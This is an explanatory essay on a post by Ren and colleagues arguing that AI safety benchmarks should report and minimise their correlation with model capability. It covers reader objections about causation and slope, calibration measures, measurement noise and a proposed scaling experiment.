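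### Which safety problems to work on

A funder has to compare what will happen if a project goes ahead with what will happen if it doesn't. This requires a forecast of how a safety property will change as models grow and an estimate of what the project's method would add to those larger models.

Ren and colleagues base their advice mainly on the forecast. They draw on the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods that make clever use of a fixed amount. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise strongly with capability, they expect the property to improve in later models anyway. They therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that scale will leave unsolved or make worse. The post adds that the computing budget for safety may be small when AI takes over AI research, so wasting it on general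 capability would be a serious loss.

They also suggest judging a new method partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. There are hints of this in earlier experiments, where the robustness of text classifiers and document-search models improved more smoothly with size after adversarial training. If a method achieves this and developers adopt it widely, researchers can move on to other problems.

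Ren and colleagues also advise designers of new safety benchmarks to report each benchmark's correlation with capability and to try to keep it low. They think norms about how benchmarks are used, such as comparing methods only on the same model to keep capability roughly constant, are too weak. Early research on image corruption, for instance, proposed scores that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. BBQ, a test of social bias, included questions with a clear answer only for comparison with its ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures that control for capability by design, such as RMS calibration error, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy.

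Such measures are harder to build than this suggests. In the post-trained Gemma 3 models, for instance, calibration error fell with size simply because larger models were right more often. Such a measure can still follow capability when models are overconfident. Comparisons on the same model are also still needed to show that a particular method caused an improvement.

The most serious objection to the advice is that a correlation with capability doesn't show that capability or scale causes the improvement. A reader of the post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety work. If that work made the models safer, moving researchers to other problems would remove the cause of the improvement. The reader also noted that developers could lower a benchmark's correlation by adding more models with strong safety training to the sample.

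In reply, adamk, a co-author, agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are in the sample, but defended them as a practical starting point. The correlations make most sense, adamk said, among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. Comparing base models is a partial check, since they haven't had post-training. TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability at 69.7% among base models and 81.2% among chat models, so post-training can't explain most of that correlation, though better pretraining data could. Base models can't provide this check for properties that depend heavily on post-training, such as refusal.

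Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked how to account for the slope of the relationship. If scores on an honesty test rose steadily from 20% for the weakest model to 22% for the strongest, the rank correlation would be 100%, but scale would have solved almost none of the problem. adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters, and that a targeted method can stand out on a benchmark where scores barely change with capability. A funder should therefore look at how far scores rise and whether they are approaching an acceptable level.

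A low correlation with capability is ambiguous, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Scores drawn at random would have no correlation with capability and would measure nothing. A noisy test of capability can also look like a test of something else. If random error accounts for three quarters of the variation in a benchmark's scores, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4, at the edge of what Ren and colleagues call low. To rule out both problems, a benchmark's designers can check that it gives similar results when repeated, and that its scores change when they deliberately change the property it is meant to measure.

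Researchers could test the causal question with a grid like those for adversarial training. They would train models of at least four sizes on the same data, both without a safety method and with it at several strengths, and repeat each run. The runs without the method would show the effect of scale alone, and the others would show what the method adds at each size. Even four sizes and three strengths, with three runs of each combination, would take 48 training runs including those without the method, which few groups can afford at the largest sizes. A cheaper version applies the method after pretraining to an existing family of base models, so only the last stage of training has to be repeated. It can't show the effects of methods used during pretraining, but it tests whether larger models in the family would be safer without the safety work.
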